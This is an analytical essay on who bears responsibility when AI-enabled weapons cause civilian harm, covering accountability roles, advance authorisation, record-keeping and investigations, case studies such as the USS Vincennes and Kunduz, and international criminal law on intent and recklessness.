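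Other decisions have no owner because nobody notices that they are decisions. A new commander who keeps his predecessor's settings has chosen them, even if he never looked at them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes how Australian defence policy deals with this kind of handover. Under that policy, every function that uses AI must have a named "Accountable Officer" who answers for what it does, and the armed forces must record each delegation and each transfer to another officer. The delegations run down the chain of command, which must be human throughout, as Stop Killer Robots told the UN talks.

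The Australian officer also chooses how people will control the system, for example by approving each action, so the role carries real power. But being responsible for a whole function is a broad job for one officer. An Accountable Officer for the airfield gun could fairly be held responsible for choosing between approval and supervision, but for the training data only if somebody had told her what was missing from it. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each officer's authority in software that checks a system's actions against it. The design is their own, and they have not yet tested it in the field. The software could show who held the authority on a given night, but not whether that person understood the gun.

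Making several people responsible for a decision can be less safe than making one person responsible, because each may rely on the others to check it. Suppose one engineer who alone must approve a software update would catch 80 percent of serious faults and miss 20 percent. If the ministry instead requires three signatures, and each signatory trusts the other two and catches only 30 percent, then 34 percent of serious faults will get past all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), assuming their checks are independent. Three signatories who each still caught 80 percent would together miss fewer than 1 percent. A ministry can find out how carefully its signatories check by planting faults and counting how many they catch.

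Joint ownership also leaves nobody to settle a disagreement. If the tower and the operator share the decision to keep firing, but only one wants to stop, the gun keeps firing until they agree. It is better to let several people stop the gun and only one authorise it to fire. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends "distributed responsibility", shared among people at different stages of a system's life in a way that others can trace. Each decision can still have a single owner, because the responsibility is shared by giving different people different decisions.

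### The overlooked integrators

The radar's four-second delay is a typical problem for an integrator, one of the people who fit a system into the existing equipment, procedures and chain of command. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) includes engineers, project managers, lawyers and specialists in human behaviour in this group. They must understand developers who may know little about war and users who may know little about software. Nobody notices integrators when they do the job well. Müller and colleagues observed in a 2025 draft of the article that people tend to blame failures on "design faults" or "user error", but neither phrase describes a mismatch between two sound products.

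Müller and colleagues illustrate this with the senior American officials who discussed an imminent attack in Yemen on Signal, a public messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist because an official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked, and no one hacked anything. Müller and colleagues write that well-trained integrators would "no doubt" have found the weakness beforehand. That is probably true of the technical weakness, but the officials would have had to ask an integrator and then accept an inconvenient answer.

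The article is more persuasive on why they might not have accepted it. Users of military AI can be ministers or generals, while integrators are sometimes outside consultants whom those users can dismiss, so an integrator may keep quiet about a risk. Under the test, she has the information but lacks the authority. Müller and colleagues want armed forces to treat integration as a safety-critical job and to involve integrators before anyone builds the model. At the airfield, the lead integrator would also need someone to hear her objections other than the programme manager, who wants the gun delivered on time.

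She has to use that authority with some care. Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users may bypass a safeguard they find too restrictive or complicated. If the checks at each start-up took 20 minutes, a tired crew might leave the gun on all day.

Their article concerns software that advises governments on going to war, where nobody can rerun history to see whether the advice was right. An integrator at an airfield has an easier task, because she can measure a delay and show the result to the commander. A programme without an integrator is therefore harder to excuse.

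### Authorising actions in advance

For some systems, a unit cannot validly assign anyone to supervise, however many operators it has, because the enemy may jam the radio link or the threat may arrive too fast for anyone to react. Boardman and McNeish conclude that people may then be able to control the system only before it is used, and that this places a heavier burden on everyone who made the earlier decisions.

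In the chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt proposes a document for this purpose, the advance control directive. A commander signs it to authorise what a system may do later, under stated conditions, when nobody can intervene. It is modelled on the medical advance directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide.

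Before signing the directive, the commander rehearses in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that a person can follow them. At the airfield, a ten-second exchange of fire might take ten minutes on the screen, and a quiet month might take an afternoon. Devitt suggests that the directive include the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, the missions and surroundings it is cleared for, the legal obligations, the commander's own goals and attitude to risk, and what happens to a damaged machine. The directive also separates the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised, so it partly serves the same purpose as the responsibility table.

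A directive for the gun might authorise one software version to attack unidentified drones within 1 kilometre of the runway on clear nights, limit it to two attacks, and expire at dawn. It would also have to address the medical drone whose transmitter has failed. The commander could accept that the gun will attack any drone that isn't transmitting, or require the hospital to announce its flights and the operator to stop the gun while they pass. If the gun then shot down a medical drone, an inquiry could tell from the directive whether the commander had considered that possibility, which it could not tell from the gun's settings alone.

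The signature counts only if the commander was properly informed. Misleading or incomplete information can undermine the validity of a medical directive, and Devitt applies the same principle to command. A commander who received partial information to suit somebody's agenda did not choose freely enough to be morally responsible for the result.

She also reports that medical directives, her model, have some uses, but that much research finds no link between them and the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways that people did not foresee in earlier conversations. She replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited to functions that planners can foresee, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. That reply fails for any system that adjusts its own settings. Even when the system is fixed, its surroundings can change, as a patient's illness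 does. A directive therefore needs a rule for conditions it does not cover, but the gun has no fallback that is safe for everyone.

The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* has a similar aim but relies on maps. Commanders would set how much autonomy to allow in each part of the battlefield, for a limited time, based on the risk there and the capabilities that testers have certified. Humans would exercise responsibility by choosing the program and drawing the map rather than by approving individual attacks. A map is quicker to prepare than a long directive and easier for a unit to follow, but it records less of what the commander understood. Whoever draws the map also needs reliable information about who is in each area, and a map of a town may be wrong within an hour.

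### Accepting responsibility for whatever happens

A directive covers only what somebody foresaw. To cover the rest, someone of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to be responsible for everything the system does, even if nothing but that agreement connects them to the harm. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They are replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that robots able to make their own decisions would be independent enough for people to deny responsibility, yet too unlike people to be blamed themselves. Champagne and Tonkens explain that, in return for the prestige of the office, the holder gives up some freedom by accepting responsibility for events they can't predict.

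Politicians sometimes take responsibility in a similar way. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, although an official inquiry later declined to blame the government for the invasion. His resignation meant that someone had answered to the public for the failure. A general who had promised to resign if the system made a wrongful attack would also have a strong reason to ask for better tests before it was used.

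The proposal works much less well for moral blame, which depends on what a person knew and could have done. If a general agreed to take the blame for any theft his soldiers committed, the agreement would not make him a thief. He might deserve blame for signing recklessly, but he would deserve it from the day he signed, even if the soldiers stole nothing. The people who chose badly might also escape blame, because investigators who already have someone willing to accept it have less reason to look for the engineer who skipped a test.

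The objection is weaker when the total harm is predictable. With its full area, the gun makes an average of two wrong attacks in 100 nights, so a general who approves it for ten airfields can expect about 73 a year. With the smaller area and the same error rate, he can expect about nine. He cannot tell which aircraft the guns will wrongly attack, but it is fair to hold him responsible for the number because he can know it roughly in advance and has the authority to choose the setting. It would be unfair to hold him responsible in the same way for a fault that the supplier concealed, but making him accept responsibility in advance for everything the system does would treat the two alike.

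### The moral crumple zone

In practice, responsibility often falls on someone who never agreed to it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 the researcher M. C. Elish used "moral crumple zone" for the opposite case, where the person nearest an automated system takes the blame when it fails. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises her examples from aviation, where investigators kept blaming pilots as automation grew and gave the automation little scrutiny. The operator of the airfield gun would be in this position if he had 33 seconds to do a 40-second check and an inquiry asked only why he had failed to press the button.

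Organisations have reasons to let this happen. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue but seldom the most culpable. A human approver may also be there mainly to satisfy a policy. Boardman and McNeish report that some delegates at the UN talks call this nominal control.

Devitt's *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies the idea to the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people, but in her account nobody higher up took responsibility for the combination of people and technology that led to the attack. The case fits the concept imperfectly, because one of the 16 was a general and some of the others had made serious mistakes. Those who made mistakes could still have received more than their share of the blame.

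Research on civilian vehicles suggests that the public sometimes blames parties other than the person closest to the harm. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a finding that people held the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible even though they lacked direct control, partly because people expected them to foresee harm. It also cites a study in which people attributed more responsibility to manufacturers and government when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. Military inquiries may reach different conclusions, since the organisation that bought the system often runs them.

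### What would make acceptance fair

The blank cheque and the crumple zone both separate responsibility from control. Unlike the operator, the general volunteers to take responsibility, but signing would not by itself improve the operator's position. Accepting responsibility is fair when it covers stated risks that the person understands and can reduce.

Suppose the airfield commander receives a page with the expected number of wrong attacks for each area, a warning that the gun attacks any silent drone, and a statement that nobody has shown it to be accurate in fog. He signs to accept its use in the smaller area on clear nights. If the gun later hits a passing aircraft on a clear night, he answers for having accepted that risk. If the testers hid that errors come in bursts, they answer for the extra attacks. His acceptance should end when the software, the traffic or the threat changes,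 and it should not release anyone else in the table from their duty.

The consequences should also match what he accepted. It would be fair to make him explain the choice in public, to remove him from command if he chose carelessly, or to have the damage paid for from his budget. His signature would not justify punishing him as though he had meant to attack the aircraft.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* suggests asking whether a role demands too much of someone or conflicts with their other duties. An operator who must also answer the base's radio may have to neglect one task for the other, and whoever wrote the roster is responsible for that. A commander whose promotion depends on keeping the gun running has a similar conflict and is only partly free to refuse.

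A commander who is free to refuse a system can still be wrong to refuse it. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence department institute in Hawaii, argues that a commander does not avoid blame by rejecting AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm or protected friendly forces. The argument depends on good evidence that the system would have done so, and for many systems that evidence does not exist. Where it does, a commander who leaves the anti-drone gun off on a clear night is responsible for that decision and for the drone that gets through.

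## Keeping records and investigating a harmful strike

Suppose the airfield gun shoots down the medical drone, and the commander, the duty officer and the operator had all signed for their duties that night. Investigators can tell from the signatures whom to question, but to find out what those people and the gun did, they also need records that somebody arranged to keep long before the accident.

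### What to record

| Record | Question it helps answer | Example from the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | Had anyone tested and approved this version? | Version 4.2, with the compressed detector that the supplier installed in May |
| Settings and target profile | What had people told the gun to attack? | A 1-kilometre area; a missing identification signal counts as hostile |
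| Sensor inputs | What could the gun detect? | Raw radar and camera data from the two minutes before the shot |
| Outputs shown to the crew | What could the operator know? | A red "hostile" symbol with no confidence score |
| Human actions, with times | Who did what, and in what order? | The operator picks up the phone 12 seconds before the shot |
| Later changes | Has anyone altered the system since? | An automatic update arrives the next morning |

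Raw sensor data takes up the most storage, so a unit may keep it only for the minutes around each attack. It should also keep the data for attacks that the operator refused and for a sample of the aircraft that the gun didn't target. Otherwise investigators can't compare the fatal case with similar ones that ended well.

The clocks on the gun and the operator's console have to agree. Suppose the gun logs its shot at 02:14:06 and the console logs the stop button at 02:14:07. The operator seems to have pressed the button a second too late. But if the console's clock is two seconds fast, he pressed it a second before the shot, and the fault lies in the connection between the button and the gun.

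The UN experts dropped traceability from their text, so a ministry that wants these records must require them in its purchase contract. It should also keep a copy where neither the unit nor the supplier can alter it.

### What a log cannot explain

A log might show that the detector scored the medical drone 0.93 for "hostile" and that the gun fired at anything above 0.9, but it would not show why the detector gave that score. The score comes from millions of multiplications and additions, and an engineer could save every result without finding a reason that a person would recognise.

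Investigators can learn more by changing the input. If they blank out the cargo box under the drone and the score falls to 0.2, the detector was relying on the box, at least for this image. It may have associated such boxes with bombs, but investigators would need to test that on other images. Tools that colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most can mislead. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that several such tools produced much the same picture after the researchers replaced the model's learned values with random ones. A language model's explanation of its answer is another output, and it may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

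DKI APCSS points out that human decisions under stress are opaque too, and that software can leave a fuller record than a person's memory of the information considered and the options rejected. Using machines therefore need not make investigations harder. But the chapter distinguishes accountability from traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. A complete log of the attack on the medical drone makes nobody accountable if only the gun's own unit may read it, or if its readers have no power to question the commander.

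### Conducting the investigation

The first task is to secure the records. Someone outside the unit should copy the logs, stop automatic updates and preserve the gun's computer as it was. Investigators should interview the crew members separately, before they compare recollections or see the logs.

Next, investigators rebuild the system as it was used that night. They need the compressed detector that was running on the gun, not the supplier's original model. They also need the settings, the base radar with its usual delays, and an account of the weather and the crew's workload.

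Investigators can then rerun the system on the recorded inputs. If the gun attacks the drone in all 100 reruns, the reconstruction is probably good. If it attacks in only 60, chance or small differences in timing played a part, or the records lack something that mattered. Investigators can also change one condition at a time. For example, the gun may hold fire when they restore the missing identification signal. These reruns help explain one event, but cannot establish how often the gun makes such errors.

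After that, investigators separate the causes. For each one, they ask whether the drone would have survived if only that factor had been different.

| Possible cause | What investigators might find | Would a change have saved the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nobody told the planners that medical drones used the airfield | Probably |
| Design | The profile treats every silent drone as hostile | Yes |
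| Data | The detector's training images included no medical drones | No; a detector trained on them still passes it to the gun as a silent drone |
| Integration | The base radar sent its data on time | No |
| Crew | The operator had 33 seconds for a 40-second phone call | Not by working harder |
| Command | The commander chose the smaller area, which left no time for the call | Yes, if the tower knew about the flight |
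| Enemy action | The transmitter failed by itself, without jamming | No |

Several answers can be "yes" at once, so it makes little sense to say that the design caused 60 percent of the accident and the commander 40 percent. The table also does not determine who is to blame. The commander may have had good reason to choose the smaller area, because it reduces the expected number of wrong attacks.

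Finally, somebody has to decide who receives the findings, and when. Other units with the same gun need a warning within days, even if the inquiry takes a year. The supplier needs enough detail to fix the profile. The families need to know what happened and who decided what, and prosecutors need any evidence of a crime.

Different audiences may require separate inquiries into a harmful strike. Civil aviation investigators aim to prevent the next accident and do not assign blame, partly so that witnesses will speak freely. If an armed force adopts that method and never opens a separate inquiry into misconduct, it may learn how the drone failed without holding anyone accountable.

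### The duty to investigate, and who carries it out

The 1949 Geneva Conventions require states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of civilians, and to bring them before a court. Additional Protocol I requires the states bound by it to make their commanders report breaches to the competent authorities. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, every state must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by its own forces.

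These duties apply when a violation is suspected, so an apparent accident may not trigger them. But no one can tell an accident from a crime without first establishing the facts. A sensible policy is therefore to conduct an initial inquiry into every credible report of civilian deaths, and to open a criminal investigation if that inquiry finds grounds for one.

Where human rights law applies, it requires more, including a prompt and adequately independent investigation. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Germany's investigation of a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, but held that the colonel who ordered the strike should not have taken part in investigating it. The United States does not accept that the main human rights treaty it has joined binds its forces abroad.

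Armed forces usually investigate themselves, which is practical because their investigators hold security clearances, understand the weapons and can order soldiers to hand over records. But the command that appoints the investigator may have made some of the decisions under investigation.

A US Army review completed in 2026 shows that an investigation's findings can contradict its own evidence. The review examined an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March. It concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to protect them, according to the Associated Press article *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*. But sworn statements in the same file describe failed attempts to obtain a counter-drone system, which the Army said was "not a priority" for the site. These witnesses were American soldiers whom the investigators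 could easily question, whereas investigation files often contain no statements from foreign civilians.

The visible parts of the review recommend no discipline, according to International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. The article reports an official's explanation that the review looked at the facts of the attack, and that finding misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry. Readers of any military report should therefore check what its investigators were ordered to decide, because a report that finds no misconduct is weak evidence that none occurred if nobody was looking for it.

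### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and, about seven minutes after first detecting it, hit it with two missiles. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported 290 deaths.

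In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship had Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many aircraft at once and directs missiles against them. Within three days, couriers took the system's data tapes to a naval laboratory in the United States. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air*, Fogarty (1988) compared the tapes with the crew's testimony and reports.

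| | On the Aegis tapes | In the crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout; about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A civilian code only | A military code that Iranian F-14s had used |

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but his signal reader did not follow it automatically and stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. At least one sailor remembered 7,800 feet as the airliner's altitude before the shot, but it was the altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreckage fell.

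That doesn't explain why the captain received reports, before he fired, that the aircraft was descending. The sailor who made most of those reports had a console that showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that the sailor had misread the console or had called out distances that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously makes the data fit that expectation.

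*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, gives another explanation. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then relabelled it 4131 and gave the old number to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, someone correctly told him that it was descending, at 450 knots.

Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over 4131, but his reasoning does not exclude the mistake Cox describes. His timeline shows that about two minutes before launch, an operator looked up 4474 for five seconds. At that time the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported. This makes Cox's explanation plausible but does not prove that the result of the lookup reached the captain.

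Investigators could not settle the question from the tapes because technicians could not extract the data from the Aegis displays. They had an excellent record of the airliner, but only a partial record of what the crew who shot it down were looking at. The recordings did not allow them to determine what the captain and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles.

The case also does not quite fit Kahn and colleagues' description of a crew that overrode a correct identification. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Aegis held correct data, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

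Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by US Navy personnel and judged that the captain had acted prudently on the information he used. He also found that Iran shared responsibility for the shootdown because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. He thought Aegis had worked excellently and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

A system that worked as designed may still have a design fault. The large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding it and investigate making the signal reader follow the selected aircraft. Either change might have exposed an error that morning.

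Nobody was punished. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, issued a private letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console in front of him. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary agreed. Cox reports that the captain received a medal at the end of his tour.

Fogarty was on Crist's own staff, and Crist's command was in charge of American forces in the Gulf. The Pentagon published a 53-page version of the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Censors had removed the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters while pursuing the gunboats. Crowe told reporters the ship had been in international waters, and later admitted this was wrong.

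Cox still considers the report accurate about the shootdown itself. The omission matters more for judging the captain. The false reports largely excuse what he did in the last few minutes before the shootdown. But some fellow officers thought he had created the emergency by seeking a fight, which the false reports would not excuse.

### The Kunduz hospital

The American attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015 also began with mistaken identity, but this time the military disciplined people involved. The crew of an AC-130 gunship was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off early, without the usual briefing, and its data link had failed. After it moved away to avoid a possible missile, the target coordinates led its sensors to an open field. The crew then chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description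 and fired on it for about half an hour.

The hospital was on the military's list of places not to attack, but the crew did not have the list at hand. Hospital staff phoned American officials during the attack, and the firing continued for some time after they called.

Investigators from outside the Afghanistan command found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people were disciplined, with penalties including removal from command and letters of reprimand, but nobody faced criminal charges. The military said the strike was not a war crime because the crew had not known it was attacking a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry by an independent international commission, which needed consent from the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it.

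The facts of the two cases also differed, so the different outcomes do not prove that outside investigators are stricter. The Vincennes crew believed a fighter was about to attack their ship, and their captain had less than four minutes between learning of it and deciding to fire. The gunship's crew faced a much less immediate threat and had more chances to check.

### The strikes on Iran in 2026

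On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Central Command, which carried out the attack, is again in charge of the investigation, which began in March. The Pentagon had not published the report by mid-October.

Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from anonymous officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* attributes the same account to Bloomberg, so the many articles that repeat it do not independently confirm it.

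| Question | Official US position | Account of anonymous officials | Still unknown publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | No public acceptance of responsibility | The United States; some Pentagon staff knew within hours | Who approved the target |
| Why was it a target? | Under investigation | A database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site | Why nobody corrected the entry |
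| What did AI do? | It helps process information; people decide what to attack | Some staff relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence | Whether Maven or a person ranked the school as a priority |
| Who checked for civilians? | Under investigation | No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Whether such a review would have stopped the strike |

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. One analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. As at Kunduz, somebody in the military had information that could have prevented the attack, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

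The officials also said that the order to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day left less time for checking. They said Maven had reduced the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that cuts had shrunk Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. According to JURIST, a Palantir executive had called Maven "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran. Both statements can be true, since software can speed up a campaign without causing a particular error. But if staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence and Palantir did not expect it to, no one was responsible for a necessary check. An investigator would want to know who had told the staff what the software could do.

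In September a UN fact-finding mission reported that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. According to Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack, and another that killed 22 people in Lamerd the same day, were war crimes. Such a finding requires less proof than a criminal conviction. The public evidence does not establish whether AI helped select the target in Lamerd.

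It also does not establish that AI chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, though it cites earlier press reports that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the campaign. The mistaken database entry could also have misled a team working entirely by hand. A slower process would have given people more time to notice a playground, but nobody outside the investigation can say whether they would have looked.

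The delay in publishing the report is now also in dispute. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had put off a related intelligence review. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff they meant to hold the main report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had described it as nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could postpone that deadline by keeping the investigation open.

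Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Investigators could run both versions on the Minab file, with and without the analyst's note from 2019, to see whether the new checks would have flagged a problem. Investigators would need the old version, its data and a record of the screens to learn what the staff saw in February.

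## Deciding whether an individual committed a crime

An investigation can establish who chose the gun's settings and what the operator saw on the screen, but a criminal court must decide whether each accused person is guilty. When a system attacks civilians, a prosecutor must prove a prohibited act, a link between that act and the accused, and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives the court jurisdiction over natural persons only, so the ICC cannot try a machine or the company that built it.

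Bo (2025) wrote in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that no one had yet been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI-enabled targeting. Lawyers therefore have to predict verdicts from treaty wording and cases about ordinary weapons.

Most such cases would probably come before national or military courts. The International Criminal Court can generally try someone only if the crime happened on a member state's territory or the accused is a national of a member state, and it acts only when national courts fail to. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members.

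### The prohibited act and the link to the accused

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI report (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), explains that Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute define the crime of attacking civilians differently. The Protocol requires that the attack cause death or serious injury, while the Statute requires only that it be directed at civilians. If a commander aimed the airfield gun at a civilian aircraft and it missed, an ICC prosecutor could still charge the completed crime.

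The treaties also differ on disproportionate attacks. The Protocol covers civilian harm that is "excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage, while the Rome Statute requires the harm to be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage, which is harder to prove.

Neither treaty makes it a crime merely to neglect precautions, such as phoning the control tower. Neglect can still be evidence of intent, because a commander who skips an easy check may have wanted the result it would have prevented. Bo and colleagues also find no clearly defined crime of launching an attack that is not aimed at a specific military objective. That gap matters for a weapon that searches an area for anything matching its target profile.

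Next, the prosecutor has to connect the attack to something the accused did. Switching on the gun is plainly an act, but Bo cites the law professor Paola Gaeta, who questions whether an attack caused by a system failure counts as the user's act. This doubt is more serious when the gun malfunctions than when it works according to its settings.

It may also be difficult to convict an operator who sees that the gun is about to attack a civilian aircraft, has time to press the stop button and does nothing. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule of this kind because its drafters could not agree on the terms. Marta Bo's *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) adds that the law usually treats a failure to act as committing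 a crime only where the crime is defined by its result. The operator would therefore be easier to convict under a national law based on the Protocol than at the ICC. This could affect many cases, since Bo expects supervision to become people's main role and failures of supervision to become a main cause of civilian harm.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision says otherwise. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. A person who thinks only that civilians might die does not clearly meet either definition.

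Many legal systems also punish people who knowingly take a bad risk. In common-law countries, a person is reckless if they foresee a forbidden result and take an unjustified risk of causing it. Civil-law countries have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, which applies when a person foresees the result and accepts it or is indifferent to it. A negligent person does not foresee the harm but should have.

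Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the ICC excluded both recklessness and *dolus eventualis* from Article 30 in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Bo and colleagues say the status of *dolus eventualis* is still debated, partly because the provision on attacking civilians uses the word "intentionally", which might mean something different from Article 30. A wider reading is difficult because Article 22 of the Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly, not to extend them by analogy, and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

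Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" instead. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, this covers a person who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, took the same view in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, but that negligence is not enough.

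In a passage reproduced by Case Matrix Network, a legal research service, the tribunal also required that the attacker "was aware, or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. A careless mistake about who the victims were might therefore be enough for a conviction, even though the same judges said that negligence was not. A later court would have to reconcile the two statements.

Not everyone accepts the tribunal's reading as law. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Brian Cox, 2021) disputes that recklessness is sufficient for war crimes under customary law, and questions the role of tribunals' judgments in establishing that law. A court that agreed with Cox would apply nearly the same standard under either treaty.

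### Four versions of one attack

Suppose the airfield gun destroys a light aircraft at night and kills the pilot and passenger. The aircraft's transmitter had failed, and it was small, slow and low enough to match the target profile. The following versions of this case differ only in what was in the commander's mind, so the gun's log would be the same in each.

| The commander's state of mind | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I, if "wilfully" includes recklessness | A national law that also punishes negligence |
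|---|---|---|---|
| He wanted the passenger dead, knew the aircraft would be silent and left the gun on to kill him | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty of a more serious offence |
| The tower had told him that a silent civilian aircraft was coming, and he knew the gun attacked every silent aircraft that fitted the profile | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty of a more serious offence |
| He had read that some local aircraft had unreliable transmitters, and left the gun on anyway | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty, if the risk was unjustified | Probably guilty |
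| The warning about the transmitters was on his desk, but he had not read it | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |

The commander who wanted the passenger dead used the gun as a tool, and it is no defence that the software chose when to fire. It would be hard to prove what he wanted, though. Bo and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon can help its user conceal intent. Here the gun's settings alone would look like those for an ordinary night's defence, so a prosecutor would need his messages, his calls to the tower or a witness.

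The commander who knew that the gun would attack the aircraft might say that he only wanted to stop a drone raid and would have been glad if the pilot had turned back. Bo and colleagues treat practical certainty as sufficient under both treaties. But Bo cites a 2008 ICC pre-trial decision in the Katanga case for the view that crimes of this type require direct intent, which would give the defence an argument. The prosecutor could reply that the commander could have switched the gun off for the few minutes the aircraft took to pass. The prosecutor could also charge him with a disproportionate attack, for which knowledge is enough, but would then have to show that two deaths were clearly excessive compared with the advantage of keeping the gun on.

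The choice of standard matters most to the verdict when the commander knew of a risk and went ahead. Suppose the warning was that transmitters on a nearby flying club's aircraft failed on one flight in ten, and three of those aircraft were due that night. If the failures were independent, the chance that at least one aircraft would fly past without a working transmitter was about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). That risk is serious, but the commander would be far from knowing that the gun would kill someone. He would probably be acquitted under Article 30, but he could be convicted of a war crime under the tribunal's reading of "wilfully", unless the danger of a raid justified the risk.

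The result may also depend on the period that the court considers. If he left the gun on for ten such nights, 30 of the club's flights would pass, and the chance of at least one silent aircraft would be about 96 percent. Over a month it would be almost certain. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who adopts a month-long policy knows that it will kill someone in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the charge concerns one attack, and that on the night in question an attack was more likely not to happen. The defence has the better argument under a statute that requires judges to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, but the prosecutor describes more accurately what the commander chose.

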